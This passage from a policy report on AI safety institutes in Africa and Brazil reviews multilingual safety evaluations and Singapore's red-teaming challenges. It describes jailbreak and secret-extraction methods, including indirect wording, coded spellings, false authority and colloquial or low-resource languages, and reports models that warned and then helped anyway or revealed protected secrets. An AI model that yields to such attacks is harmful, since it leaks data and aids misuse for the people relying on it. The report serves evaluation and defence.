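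Many of the risks in the paper exist everywhere, but local conditions change them. In Ghana, criminals have used deepfakes to impersonate relatives and obtain mobile money. A diagnostic tool that works well in a European hospital may fail in a clinic with frequent power cuts, and a model trained mostly on Western data may be less accurate for African patients. A tester in London or San Francisco would probably miss these faults, because the tool would have reliable electricity and the test questions would resemble the training data.

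Segun and colleagues propose a plan with five pillars:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most vulnerable to social and economic harm.
2. Establish an African AI Safety Institute for research, testing and policy.
3. Improve the public's understanding of AI through education and campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
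5. Hold an annual forum on AI safety and security at the level of the African Union.

The language benchmarks may be the easiest part to start. If each language needs 500 questions, and native speakers spend half an hour writing and checking each one, the full set of 12,500 questions would take 6,250 hours. That is less than four years of full-time work for one person, or about 250 hours for each of 25 universities. Finding qualified people for the smaller languages would be harder than paying them. An early-warning system would cost more, because staff would have to rerun the tests on every important new model and tell governments when the results got worse.

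Public education supports the rest of the plan, because if most people cannot tell when AI has affected them, they will not report harms, and the early-warning system will depend on laboratory tests alone. More than 1,000 people registered for the Global Center's free online course on responsible AI, which is encouraging for a first course but tiny for a continent of about 1.5 billion.

The institute is the most ambitious proposal. Tech Policy Press argues for a regional body because Africa's 54 countries could hardly all build their own sophisticated testing institutions. The same argument applies to the ASEAN network, but the potential savings are larger in Africa because almost five times as many countries could share the cost. Africa's languages also cross borders, so a benchmark in Kiswahili could serve Kenya, Tanzania and several of their neighbours, and one in Hausa could serve Nigeria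 and Niger.

Human rights concerns complicate the design, because an institute that answered to African governments would have to test the surveillance systems of the governments that controlled its budget. Segun and colleagues warn that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they report activists' fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda and about cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. If any member could block a report, the institute would probably publish very little about domestic police cameras and much more about foreign chatbots. Universities and civil society groups would need seats on its board, and its scientists should decide what to publish.

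Funding would be a problem here too. The paper strongly emphasises African sovereignty and warns against dependence on American and Chinese technology companies. A continental institute that relied on aid would replace some of that dependence with dependence on donors. Dependence on research aid is milder, because the donor does not own the equipment or sell the product under test, but the institute could still lose its funding and close after an election in a donor country. Even small fixed contributions from African governments would let it keep a core staff between grants.

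### What has changed since the finding

The paper also stated that Africa had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety, but the Cape Town hub opened weeks later. The paper's finding about national institutes held for longer, until a small southern African country challenged it.

On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with AICE Africa, an organisation that supplies expertise in AI governance. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre is meant to assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, hopes it will reduce Africa's reliance on foreign institutions for such evaluations.

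The testing laboratory is still a proposal. The centre will first modernise the standards authority, partly through EswasaOne, an AI platform for standards information, certification and inspections. Training for auditors and regulators and services for industry will come later. The partners say they need validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation before certification can begin. This order is sensible because it will keep Eswatini from issuing certificates it cannot defend. If the centre eventually tests public-sector AI, someone other than the partners should test EswasaOne.

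Eswatini's centre is best classed as announced. Because it has a state sponsor and safety in its name, the claim that no African government has a dedicated AI safety body is no longer quite right. But until the laboratory opens, the gap that Segun and colleagues identified remains mostly unfilled.

Rwanda has chosen a broader body, a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which its cabinet approved on 8 June 2026. The agency is meant to govern AI and speed up its development, adoption and investment, according to The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency*. iAfrica reports that it takes over from a small AI office in the technology ministry and that its responsibilities include ethics, research and skills. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, the minister, Paula Ingabire, justified it mainly by AI's importance to growth, public services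 and competitiveness. The agency will face the same conflict as AI Malaysia, because it has to both promote and oversee AI. It could become a testing centre if the government gave it an evaluation team, but so far it has only been announced, as an agency for AI in general.

South Africa's government had published a Draft National AI Policy by April 2026. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's Draft national AI policy*, called its publication a turning point for organisations that develop, deploy or rely on AI. It is unclear whether the draft will lead to a national safety body. If the government creates one, it could contract the Cape Town hub for some of the research, which would give the hub a domestic source of income and access to ministries.

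The most likely sponsor of a shared African body is the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, announced in 2025. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) recommended that the council first convene a temporary working group to advise on safety and security, and then establish a permanent regional task force. A working group could start sooner than a full institute, since it needs only a dozen experts and a travel budget. It could begin by finding out which universities and agencies can already run an evaluation, so that the task force would know where to send the work.

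The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which appeared in October 2026, seems to be separate from the similarly named Africa AI Council. It will advise governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages and data ownership, according to Njaaga in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* Both councils are advisory, and African governments already have more sources of advice on AI safety than people who can test a system for them.

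## Brazil: a proposed institute for safety and opportunities

Brazil has no AI safety institute, and the most detailed plan for one comes from outside the government. Two research organisations in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI) and the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), published it in September 2025. They propose an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO) that would study AI's potential benefits and risks for the country. According to ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), the proposal is meant to start a national debate. The government does not seem to have decided whether to adopt the idea, so the AISO has not reached the announced stage.

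### What the institute would do

The AISO's three functions would be to do research, publish guidelines and testing protocols, and encourage cooperation among ministries, companies, universities and institutes abroad. If a Brazilian state wanted an AI tutor for its schools, for example, AISO researchers could check whether the tutor explains fractions correctly and whether pupils learn more with it. They could then turn the test into a protocol for other states and compare results with a foreign institute that had tested the same model.

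The institute would advise and have no power to make or enforce rules. CEBRI also wants it to adapt existing test methods where possible, because many are available and new ones are expensive. The institute would be a looser "hub of hubs" than India's, because it would support other institutions only if they wanted its help.

### The board and the money

The two organisations fear that whoever controls such an institute could quickly change its purpose, citing the American institute, which was under review after the change of president in 2025. They therefore want experts from several sectors to govern the AISO, and discuss two legal forms without choosing between them. An independent centre would be harder for any one group to capture, but officials would find it difficult to take part formally. A government-run body that shared decisions with outsiders would avoid that problem but have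 trouble raising money beyond the state budget.

One model for the board is the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, business, universities and civil society. CEBRI concedes that such boards tend to be slow and cautious. It wants board members to have AI expertise as well as represent a sector. That would help the board understand test reports, but it could favour companies and universities over trade unions or consumer groups, which employ few AI specialists. The design does not specify how many seats each sector would have or who would fill them.

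The AISO could have public, private or mixed funding. With mixed funding, it could become a new scientific and technological institution or join an existing one, such as Inmetro, the national institute for measurement and product standards. The design has no budget or staffing plan.

Private funding would need strict conditions, as it would in Kenya. Microsoft partly funded the proposal and is a member of CEBRI, as are Google, Amazon Web Services and Huawei. There is no evidence that any of them influenced the design, but all four sell AI or the computing it runs on, so they would gain from an institute that encouraged the use of AI.

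CEBRI and ITS Rio foresee other problems. Companies know far more about their models than an outside adviser does, so the institute would need to work closely with them without relying on their version of the facts. A narrow focus on safety could draw attention away from fairness or competitiveness. An unclear mandate could also lead to national security concerns dominating the debate. This risk is greater in Portuguese, because *segurança* means both "safety" and "security".

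### The case for a joint mandate

CEBRI argues for combining safety and opportunities because existing institutes concentrate on danger, and their work is little help to a government that wants to know where AI would be useful. Assessing usefulness also requires experts, who are scarce and expensive, especially if every ministry and company hires its own. One institute could employ them to study both. CEBRI adds that international opinion has also moved towards considering opportunities, with the Paris summit of February 2025 giving more attention to investment and competitiveness than the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park.

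CEBRI's appeal to international opinion is the weakest part of its argument. It treats the British institute's new name as a sign of the shift, but Britain replaced "safety" with "security", which has more to do with crime and national defence than with economic opportunity. Participants in CEBRI's own consultation said that newer institutes were dividing between those focused on security, as in Britain, and those focused on national development, as in France and India. Britain has since also separated AI adoption from testing.

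The point about usefulness is more persuasive, particularly for a country that mostly uses foreign models. For now, Brazilian ministries, courts and hospitals mainly decide whether to use a foreign model and for what, and they cannot decide well if they know only the risks. CEBRI does not make the argument in those terms, and some participants in its consultation wanted Brazil to produce technology rather than just consume it.

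If the social security agency tried out a foreign model on 100,000 pension claims, the average wait might fall from 60 days to 20 while wrongful refusals rose from 1,000 to 1,500. An innovation office might report only the shorter wait, and a safety institute only the 500 extra refusals. A minister needs both figures, measured on the same version of the system. A cautious version that sent every doubtful claim to a human might make few mistakes but save hardly any time. If one team measured the safety of that version and another measured the speed of a less cautious one, the minister could approve the system in the mistaken belief that a single version was both safe and fast.

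A joint institute would also have a reason to count the harm of not using AI. In this example, people who wait 60 days for a pension may fall into debt, and testing only for the model's errors would not reveal that harm.

A joint mandate reduces the number of experts needed, but only to a limited extent. The same people can measure waiting times and wrongful refusals in a single trial of pension claims. Testing whether a model could help someone attack the electricity grid requires security specialists and a secure site, and the pension trial contributes almost nothing to that work. The argument for a joint mandate is therefore good for finished systems in everyday use but poor for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

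### Whether opportunities would crowd out testing

In the proposal, "opportunities" can mean measuring AI's benefits or promoting its use. Measuring benefits, as in the pension trial, is a kind of evaluation and makes the safety results more useful. Promoting AI would give the AISO the same conflict of interest as AI Malaysia. CEBRI does not separate the two clearly. The invitation to a workshop in Brasília, in CEBRI's *Closed-door meetings*, describes an institute that "exploits" AI's economic and social opportunities, which sounds more like promotion.

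The design is also much more specific about safety than about opportunities. Most of the activities it lists, such as evaluating advanced models, stress tests and methods for assessing risk, come from existing institutes. CEBRI admits that there are few established tools for encouraging innovation and names only two, direct funding and less red tape. An adviser without a budget or regulatory powers could offer neither. The staff responsible for opportunities would probably end up doing what ministers asked, such as helping with pilot projects. If the institute had 20 technical staff, five projects with two people each would occupy half of them.

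Ministers have an incentive to ask for pilot projects, because they can launch one in front of cameras, while a test that stops a bad purchase gives them nothing to show. The board might not resist, because the companies and ministries on it would often share an interest in AI adoption.

Some of the people CEBRI consulted wanted a narrower institute. More than 40 researchers from an international network discussed the draft in Paris in February 2025, and more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government organisations, discussed it in March. Some participants advised limiting the institute to safety and risk, with a focus on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that international documents rule out, such as mass surveillance and social scoring. Participants also preferred that the institute do research rather than advocacy. CEBRI recorded this advice but kept opportunities in the institute's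 name and mandate.

Including opportunities in the institute's remit may have been right, if only to win funding. But the founding rules should then limit the opportunities work to measuring benefits and leave pilot projects to the ministries. They could also reserve a fixed share of staff time, perhaps 60%, for safety tests, and require the institute to publish benefits and harms together. The proposal includes none of these protections.

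### The government's own plans

The Senate approved Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024. The bill would set rules for AI developers and users and create a national system to regulate AI. On 8 December 2025 the presidency sent Congress a second bill, which sets out how that system would work. Marques Junior (2025), of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, reproduced the second bill in full when asking that institute for a legal opinion.

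Under the second bill, a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence would set national policy. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD). The ANPD would issue general rules and regulate AI in sectors that have no regulator, while existing regulators would cover their own sectors.

Under the bill, federal bodies "may" encourage infrastructure or support measures for evaluating the safety and transparency of AI, but the bill does not create a safety institute. The provision includes no funding and does not require anyone to act. It covers one of ten things that federal bodies may encourage, and most of the others concern developing AI and the industry around it, from locally made components to cloud services.

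Other clauses in the bill could do more for testing. Regulators could audit high-risk AI systems or order audits, and the ANPD could accredit institutions to receive data for audits and research. Accreditation would give the AISO a legal route to some of the evidence it would need, although the bill protects trade secrets and access to data might not include access to models.

CEBRI and ITS Rio worry about duplicating the work of other bodies, and there are already several candidates.

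| Body | Status | Overlap with the AISO |
|---|---|---|
| Inmetro's Artificial Intelligence Center | Recently established when CEBRI wrote | Research on AI safety and reliability |
| National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | Promised in the Brazilian AI Plan | Making AI systems easier to explain and audit |
| ANPD | Exists, but its wider AI role depends on the bills | Guidance on good practice and on checking systems against standards |
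| Committee of AI Experts and Scientists | Proposed in the second bill | Independent scientific advice |

The expert committee would be the AISO's closest competitor as an adviser. Its members would have to be independent of the industries that the system regulates, a stricter requirement than the AISO's, which plans to share control with those industries. But a committee cannot easily run tests, so the AISO would add most to the government's plans by testing systems itself. Testing is also the work that pilot projects are most likely to displace.

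Inmetro is probably the most practical host. It coordinates a network of accredited laboratories, and the inspection network already takes products from the market and sends them for testing. AI services change more often than household appliances, but the laboratories know how to write repeatable tests. However, Inmetro is a federal body that also writes compulsory technical rules, so an AISO inside it would be less independent than CEBRI wants, and companies might not see it as only an adviser.

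### The Brazilian AI Plan's money

Brazil should be able to fund a modest institute without difficulty. The Brazilian AI Plan for 2024–2028 sets aside R$23 billion (about $4.4 billion) in public investment over four years, according to IANS's *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026). If Brazil spent 0.2% of that on testing, the same share that India's AI mission allocates to its safety pillar, the institute would get about R$45 million ($9 million), while a 1% share would provide R$230 million.

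Recent spending has gone mainly to computing. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) reports that the government announced a R$2.5 billion package in August 2026, including R$1 billion for a supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development. That leaves less than R$200 million for everything else. Executive Digest's *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 ME para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* (2026) puts the total at R$2.2 billion, so the two outlets may have counted different items. A supercomputer could help a testing team run large open-weight models, but only if the government hired the team and reserved time for it.

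### Where the bills stand

The main bill has spent almost two years in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had talked to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Those talks matter because the Senate has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. By July the vote had been delayed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

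At the start of October the bill had 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 19 November it was a government priority for the end of the year but still waiting for a vote, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

Congress is considering other bills that would increase the demand for testers. In June a Chamber committee approved a consumer rights bill that includes audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

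The ANPD's future role in digital security has also become less certain because President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva divided responsibility for the field between two ministries on 3 December 2026, according to *Lula redesenha o poder sobre a segurança digital* (Queiroz, 2026).

An advisory institute could start without waiting for any of this, because it would not need the bills' powers to test systems that ministries volunteered. The AI Plan includes a transparency centre, and Inmetro already has an AI centre. The government could give either one a small testing team and begin with a system a ministry was about to buy.

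## Testing AI models in local languages: what joint exercises did and found

Two series of joint exercises have tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. The international network tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and published its first findings in February 2025. A Kenyan team scored the Kiswahili answers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has run two rounds of a red-teaming challenge with partners across Asia, in late 2024 and in January 2026. Universities in India and Malaysia took part in both rounds. Neither series covered Arabic, Portuguese or isiZulu, so the results are less directly useful to the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and South Africa.

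### How the network built its ten-language test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the network's test, which Singapore led. The testers took 699 English prompts from three existing collections. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied 400, split equally among privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48, about private or sensitive information, came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese collection. The other 251, adapted from a collection by Meta, tested resistance to jailbreaking, for example by trying to make a model reveal a password it was supposed to protect.

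The teams translated the prompts by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the results. The teams left names, computer code and ciphers unchanged. They also kept technical terms in English unless the translators knew the official equivalent, to avoid made-up terms such as "fake wisdom" for "artificial intelligence".

Even careful translation can change a test. One prompt asked a model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version spelled it "Helo", and the model refused because this was not an English word. Another prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a verb that means "copy", which sounded more innocent. If a model helps in Malay and refuses in English, the safeguard may be weaker in Malay, or the Malay question may have been milder.

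The two models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Vij and colleagues call them A and B without saying which is which, so a ministry choosing between them cannot tell which did better.

A third model labelled each answer as acceptable or not and, separately, as a refusal or not, since a model can respond safely without refusing. Native speakers then did the same, and the published rates are based on their labels. Singapore's institute scored the Malay answers and Canada's scored the Telugu ones, because Malaysia and India are not in the network.

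### Small gaps on average, large gaps under attack

The native speakers accepted an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. The rate was above 80% for A and 60% for B in every language, and no language was more than about 10–15% below English. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. The choice of model mattered even more in Kiswahili, where the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.

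Safeguards against intellectual property violations were the strongest in most languages. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Privacy was an exception to the general pattern, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B.

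Averages can hide such differences. The overall gap between French and English was only about one point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on the jailbreaking prompts and 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information. A government that saw only the average might conclude that it didn't need to test in French.

The Cantonese test, with 148 prompts, and the Farsi test, with 248, were also easier because neither included the jailbreaking prompts. Their overall scores are therefore not comparable with those for Japanese or Kiswahili.

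In several languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then helped anyway. In Kiswahili, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

In the Telugu tests, one model answered more than 75% of the prompts in English, and some of the Telugu answers were so garbled or irrelevant that the scorer could only mark them harmless. A model that barely understands Telugu can therefore look safe. A later version with better Telugu might do worse on the same test because it would understand the harmful requests. During the exercise, the testers added a "not applicable" label for some of these cases. A centre should report such answers separately, since a health ministry can't use an incomprehensible chatbot even if it is harmless.

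### How far the machine judge agreed with people

The machine judge and the native speakers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It was 5% or lower in Kiswahili, Malay, Cantonese and English.

The detailed Japanese results show that the judge can have a low rate of disagreement with humans and still miss many unacceptable answers. On the 400 MLCommons prompts, native speakers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model. The judge caught 41 and passed the other 40. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. Because most answers were harmless, the judge and the humans still agreed in 90% of cases for the first model and 95% for the second. A centre that relied on the judge alone would have reported failure rates of about 10% and 3%, compared with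 about 20% and 7.5% based on the human ratings.

Disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. In Telugu, for example, it accepted step-by-step advice on making a deepfake advertisement without permission because the answer ended with a short discussion of ethics.

The judge also missed refusals that did not come at the start of an answer. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite, and the models often explained themselves before declining.

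In Japanese the judge never rejected an answer the humans had accepted, but in Kiswahili it marked some safe answers as unacceptable. A centre therefore can't measure the judge's errors in one language and apply the same correction to another.

Human scoring was not perfectly reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Only one person scored the Telugu answers. The Japanese team also noted that scorers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have biased them towards the judge's view, in which case the true disagreement between scorers and judge was larger. Hiding that information from scorers would be an easy improvement.

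### Whether the difference could be chance

Japan's team published enough detail to check whether a gap between two languages could be due to chance. On the 251 jailbreaking prompts, attacks on one model succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese, a difference of 37.4 percentage points.

A different set of 251 prompts would have given somewhat different rates. The standard error estimates how much the difference would typically vary from one such set to another. If *p* is the failure rate in English, *q* the rate in Japanese and *n* the number of prompts in each language, then:

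standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

With *p* = 0.263, *q* = 0.637 and *n* = 251, the standard error is 0.041, or 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, runs from about 29 to 45 points. Zero is far outside this range, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

The second model's gap was smaller. The last row of the table is hypothetical and shows what would have happened if the testers had found the same rates with only 100 prompts.

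| Test | Failures in English | Failures in Japanese | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, 251 prompts | 26.3% | 63.7% | 37.4 points | 29 to 45 points |
| Second model, 251 prompts | 23% | 33% | 10 points | 2 to 18 points |
| Second model, 100 prompts (invented) | 23% | 33% | 10 points | −2 to 22 points |

With 100 prompts, the interval for a ten-point gap would include zero, so the testers could not rule out chance. This matters for small centres because a gap that size could affect a purchase.

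The calculation treats the English and Japanese prompts as unrelated, although they are translations of each other. It would be better to compare only the prompts that gave different results in the two languages. Of the 127 such cases the Korean team reported, 98 were attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 were attacks that worked only in English. If language made no difference, the split would be close to even, and one this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a million tries.

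The interval accounts for chance in which prompts the testers used, but not for errors in translation or judging. It may also be too narrow, because the 251 prompts used only 16 types of attack, and prompts of the same type give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. In French, safeguards held more than 90% of the time against one type but only 20% against another. The results also came from a single run, although earlier trial runs in English and Japanese had been fairly consistent.

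### Singapore's first round: bias in everyday questions

In Singapore's challenge, native speakers wrote their own prompts. IMDA ran the first round with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries in November 2024. The partners included the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Universiti Sains Malaysia, Indonesia's national research agency, Thailand's electronic transactions agency and Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

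The round tested models for cultural stereotypes. In workshops beforehand, participants chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. Malaysia's participants, for example, chose biases about ethnicity, religion and social class. India's chose gender, religion and caste, and a test developed abroad might not cover caste.

The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which the research programme AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. Each country tested three of them under code names.

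Participants had to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. For example, they could ask how to raise a concern with the boss about a colleague who might soon become pregnant, and see whether the answer went along with the prejudice, but they were not supposed to request an insulting story about a working woman. They could use up to three prompts and earned the most points for getting a biased answer with one. They flagged answers they thought were biased, and trained human annotators decided whether they were right.

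The annotators confirmed 408 of 829 flagged answers in English (49.2%) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67.2%). The same formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 22 percentage points for the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The totals behind these percentages include only answers that somebody had flagged, not those that participants saw and considered harmless, so the percentages are not failure rates. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while each country's own annotator scored those in its language. If a Thai annotator was stricter than the IMDA staff, Thai would look worse even if the models behaved identically in both languages. The participants may also have written better prompts in their own languages. IMDA acknowledges that fluency influenced the result and treats the findings as indicative. It saw a marked decline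 from English in the other languages, but not in Mandarin or Hindi.

The round provides better evidence that bias appears in ordinary use. In half a day, participants collected 1,335 confirmed examples, 86.1% of which took only one prompt. Flattering questions were effective at eliciting bias. When asked which of three regions a "most pretty" person came from, a model picked Seoul. When asked in Malay whether men or women were more likely to fall for scams, a model responded with a stereotype about women.

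An online follow-up in December 2024 added Tamil and produced another 1,887 confirmed examples. IMDA planned to use such data to build benchmarks. It also reported that IndiaAI was considering a similar exercise in more Indian languages. India's gender-bias benchmark for farming advice would be a related but narrower test.

### The 2026 round: secrets hidden in applications

In January 2026 more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries met for another exercise in Singapore, this time to attack seven simulated applications, including a chatbot, a coding assistant and an invoice processor. India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam took part again, and the Philippines, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Brunei joined. Participants had three hours, half for English and half for their regional language.

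Each application held a secret code, and a participant succeeded by making the application reveal it. Scoring required only checking whether the code was correct, not judging whether an answer was harmful. This method avoids most of the disputes in the ten-language test, but it works only for failures with an obvious end point, so it cannot test whether medical advice in Burmese is safe.

The partner institutes reviewed machine translations of the applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four kinds and gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

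| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in indirect wording | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Altering spelling or asking for the secret in coded form | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, social roles or false authority | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as part of a legitimate task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that the applications were more vulnerable in regional languages across most kinds of attack. This is true of three of the four kinds, but one of those gaps is a single point, and only the coded attacks show a very large difference. Attacks based on politeness or authority succeeded more often in English. IMDA gives the rates without the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate confidence intervals. The regional figure is also an average across countries, and Malay counts three times because Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore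 all tested it.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of early observations, reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English, but a single simple question in Khmer worked at once. The full report, however, describes a Cambodian team that put one Khmer question to the same application twice, with a different secret each time. The application revealed only the second secret, so a single quick success may owe a good deal to luck.

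Participants' observations about language may be more useful to other testers than the averages. Singapore's team found that formal Malay translated from English was less effective at extracting secrets than colloquial Malay. If that is generally true, translated benchmarks will make applications look safer than they are when people write colloquially. The Vietnamese team solved its easy challenges within half an hour, but the same approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Testing in one Southeast Asian language is therefore a poor substitute for testing in another.

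### What the exercises missed

None of the tested models is current. The network's two models and the four in Singapore's first round date from 2024. The 2026 round used Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma, both from 2025, so it covered only one family of models. Old open-weight models can stay in use for years, but for a ministry buying a chatbot today, these failure rates are a reason to test it rather than a prediction of how it will perform.

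Many Kenyans, like many Malaysians, mix languages. Someone might begin a question in Kiswahili, switch to English for the medical terms and finish in Sheng, Nairobi's urban slang. The network's test contained mixed language mostly by accident, for example where English names remained in a Farsi prompt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, lists language switching, dialect and unusual scripts among ways to get round safeguards. A centre could write each question in Kiswahili, in English and in a natural mixture, then compare the three failure rates.

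Both series used written prompts, but many people with limited literacy would rather speak to a phone line. Speech adds another source of error, because the software may transcribe the question wrongly before the model answers it. A patient who asks about fifteen milligrams might get a correct answer about fifty. To test for this, a centre could record the same questions in several accents and check the transcripts as well as the answers. It should include noisy recordings, since some people will call from noisy places.

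Agents need another kind of test, because the harm may come from what they do rather than what they write. An agent could refuse a request politely in Malay and still send the file. Singapore's 2026 round touched on this with a simulated vending machine, which wrongly sold drinks after participants invented a discount or an emergency. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network's separate joint exercise on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore and South Korea have since tested whether agents can complete routine work without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

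Some harms appear only when people use a system in practice. Evaluators can't tell from a single prompt whether a teenager will become dependent on a chatbot over six months, or whether clinic staff will gradually stop checking its advice. To find such harms, they have to rely on records of real cases, such as the Cape Town hub's register of harms.

### What the July 2026 guidance adds

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's initials, NAAIMES, is its first guidance for outside evaluators. It addresses several weaknesses of the ten-language test by advising evaluators to run each question more than once, report uncertainty, and check a machine judge against human decisions on a representative sample. In a multilingual test, that sample should include every language, because the judge behaved so differently in Japanese and Kiswahili.

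The guidance also suggests using prediction-powered inference to combine cheap machine scores with a few human ones. Take the Japanese test in which the judge rejected 41 of 400 answers, or about 10%. Suppose native speakers had checked a random 100 of the 400 and found 10 unacceptable answers that the judge had passed. Adding those 10 percentage points to the judge's 10% would give an estimate of 20%, which matches the full human check. The margin of error would be about 6 points, compared with 8 using only the 100 human scores. The improvement is modest because this judge was poor, and a better one would leave fewer errors for the humans to correct.

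Another recommendation is to keep the questions used for adjusting a test separate from those that produce the final result. Otherwise the evaluator may tune the prompts to suit one particular set of questions. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the result. For a centre with 500 Kiswahili questions, that could leave only 125 for the result. If the model failed on 30% of them, the margin of error would be 8 percentage points either way. A centre with few questions would often do better to tune less and keep more for the final test.

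The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, the interpretation of results and the building of new tests. Leaving out how to build tests is the most serious omission for emerging economies, because good tests in their languages often do not exist yet. The guidance also sets no priorities for evaluators with little money. The AI Security Institute says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

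For now, a team that wants to write its own test can learn more from IMDA's report on the 2024 round, which includes the instructions for both red-teamers and annotators. The network's prompts in ten languages are also public, so a team in Kenya or Malaysia could run them on a current model within weeks. But public prompts can end up in a model's training data, which may inflate its score. To check for this, the team could write about a hundred new questions in everyday Kiswahili or Malay, keep them private, and compare the model's results on the two sets.

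## What the centres do, who pays and what private firms contribute

Governments want these centres to do up to five kinds of work: evaluation, red-teaming, benchmarking, governance advice and applied AI delivery, which means building AI tools or helping ministries and firms to use them. No centre in the table does all five. Work counts as "under way" if public evidence shows that somebody has started it, even if only as a research project.

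| Centre | Legal form | Funder | Stage | Private partners | Under way | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: AI Safety Institute | Government hub with cells in universities and firms | IT ministry | Announced | Two technology companies, in research projects | Tools for evaluation and red-teaming, a benchmark, deepfake detectors | Evaluation, governance advice |
| Malaysia: MY-AISafe | Part of a state company | Government, amount not public | Announced | IBM, through a memorandum with Malaysia | None known | Evaluation, governance advice |
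| UAE: National AI Test and Validation Lab | Laboratory under the cybersecurity authority | Not public | Announced, though its partners say it is operating | Cisco, Open Innovation AI, Emircom | Evaluation, red-teaming | The same on a larger scale |
| Kenya: special envoy's office | Diplomatic office | Not public | No centre announced | Anthropic, through a declaration with Kenya | Governance advice, a share in joint evaluations | No testing centre |
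| South Africa: Cape Town hub | University hub | Canada and Britain | Staffed and funded | None in the hub; Google and Meta work with its co-founder | Research on harms | Governance advice, technical research |
| Brazil: AISO | Undecided | Undecided | Proposed by two research organisations | Microsoft, which helped fund the proposal | None | Evaluation, stress tests, governance advice, perhaps delivery |
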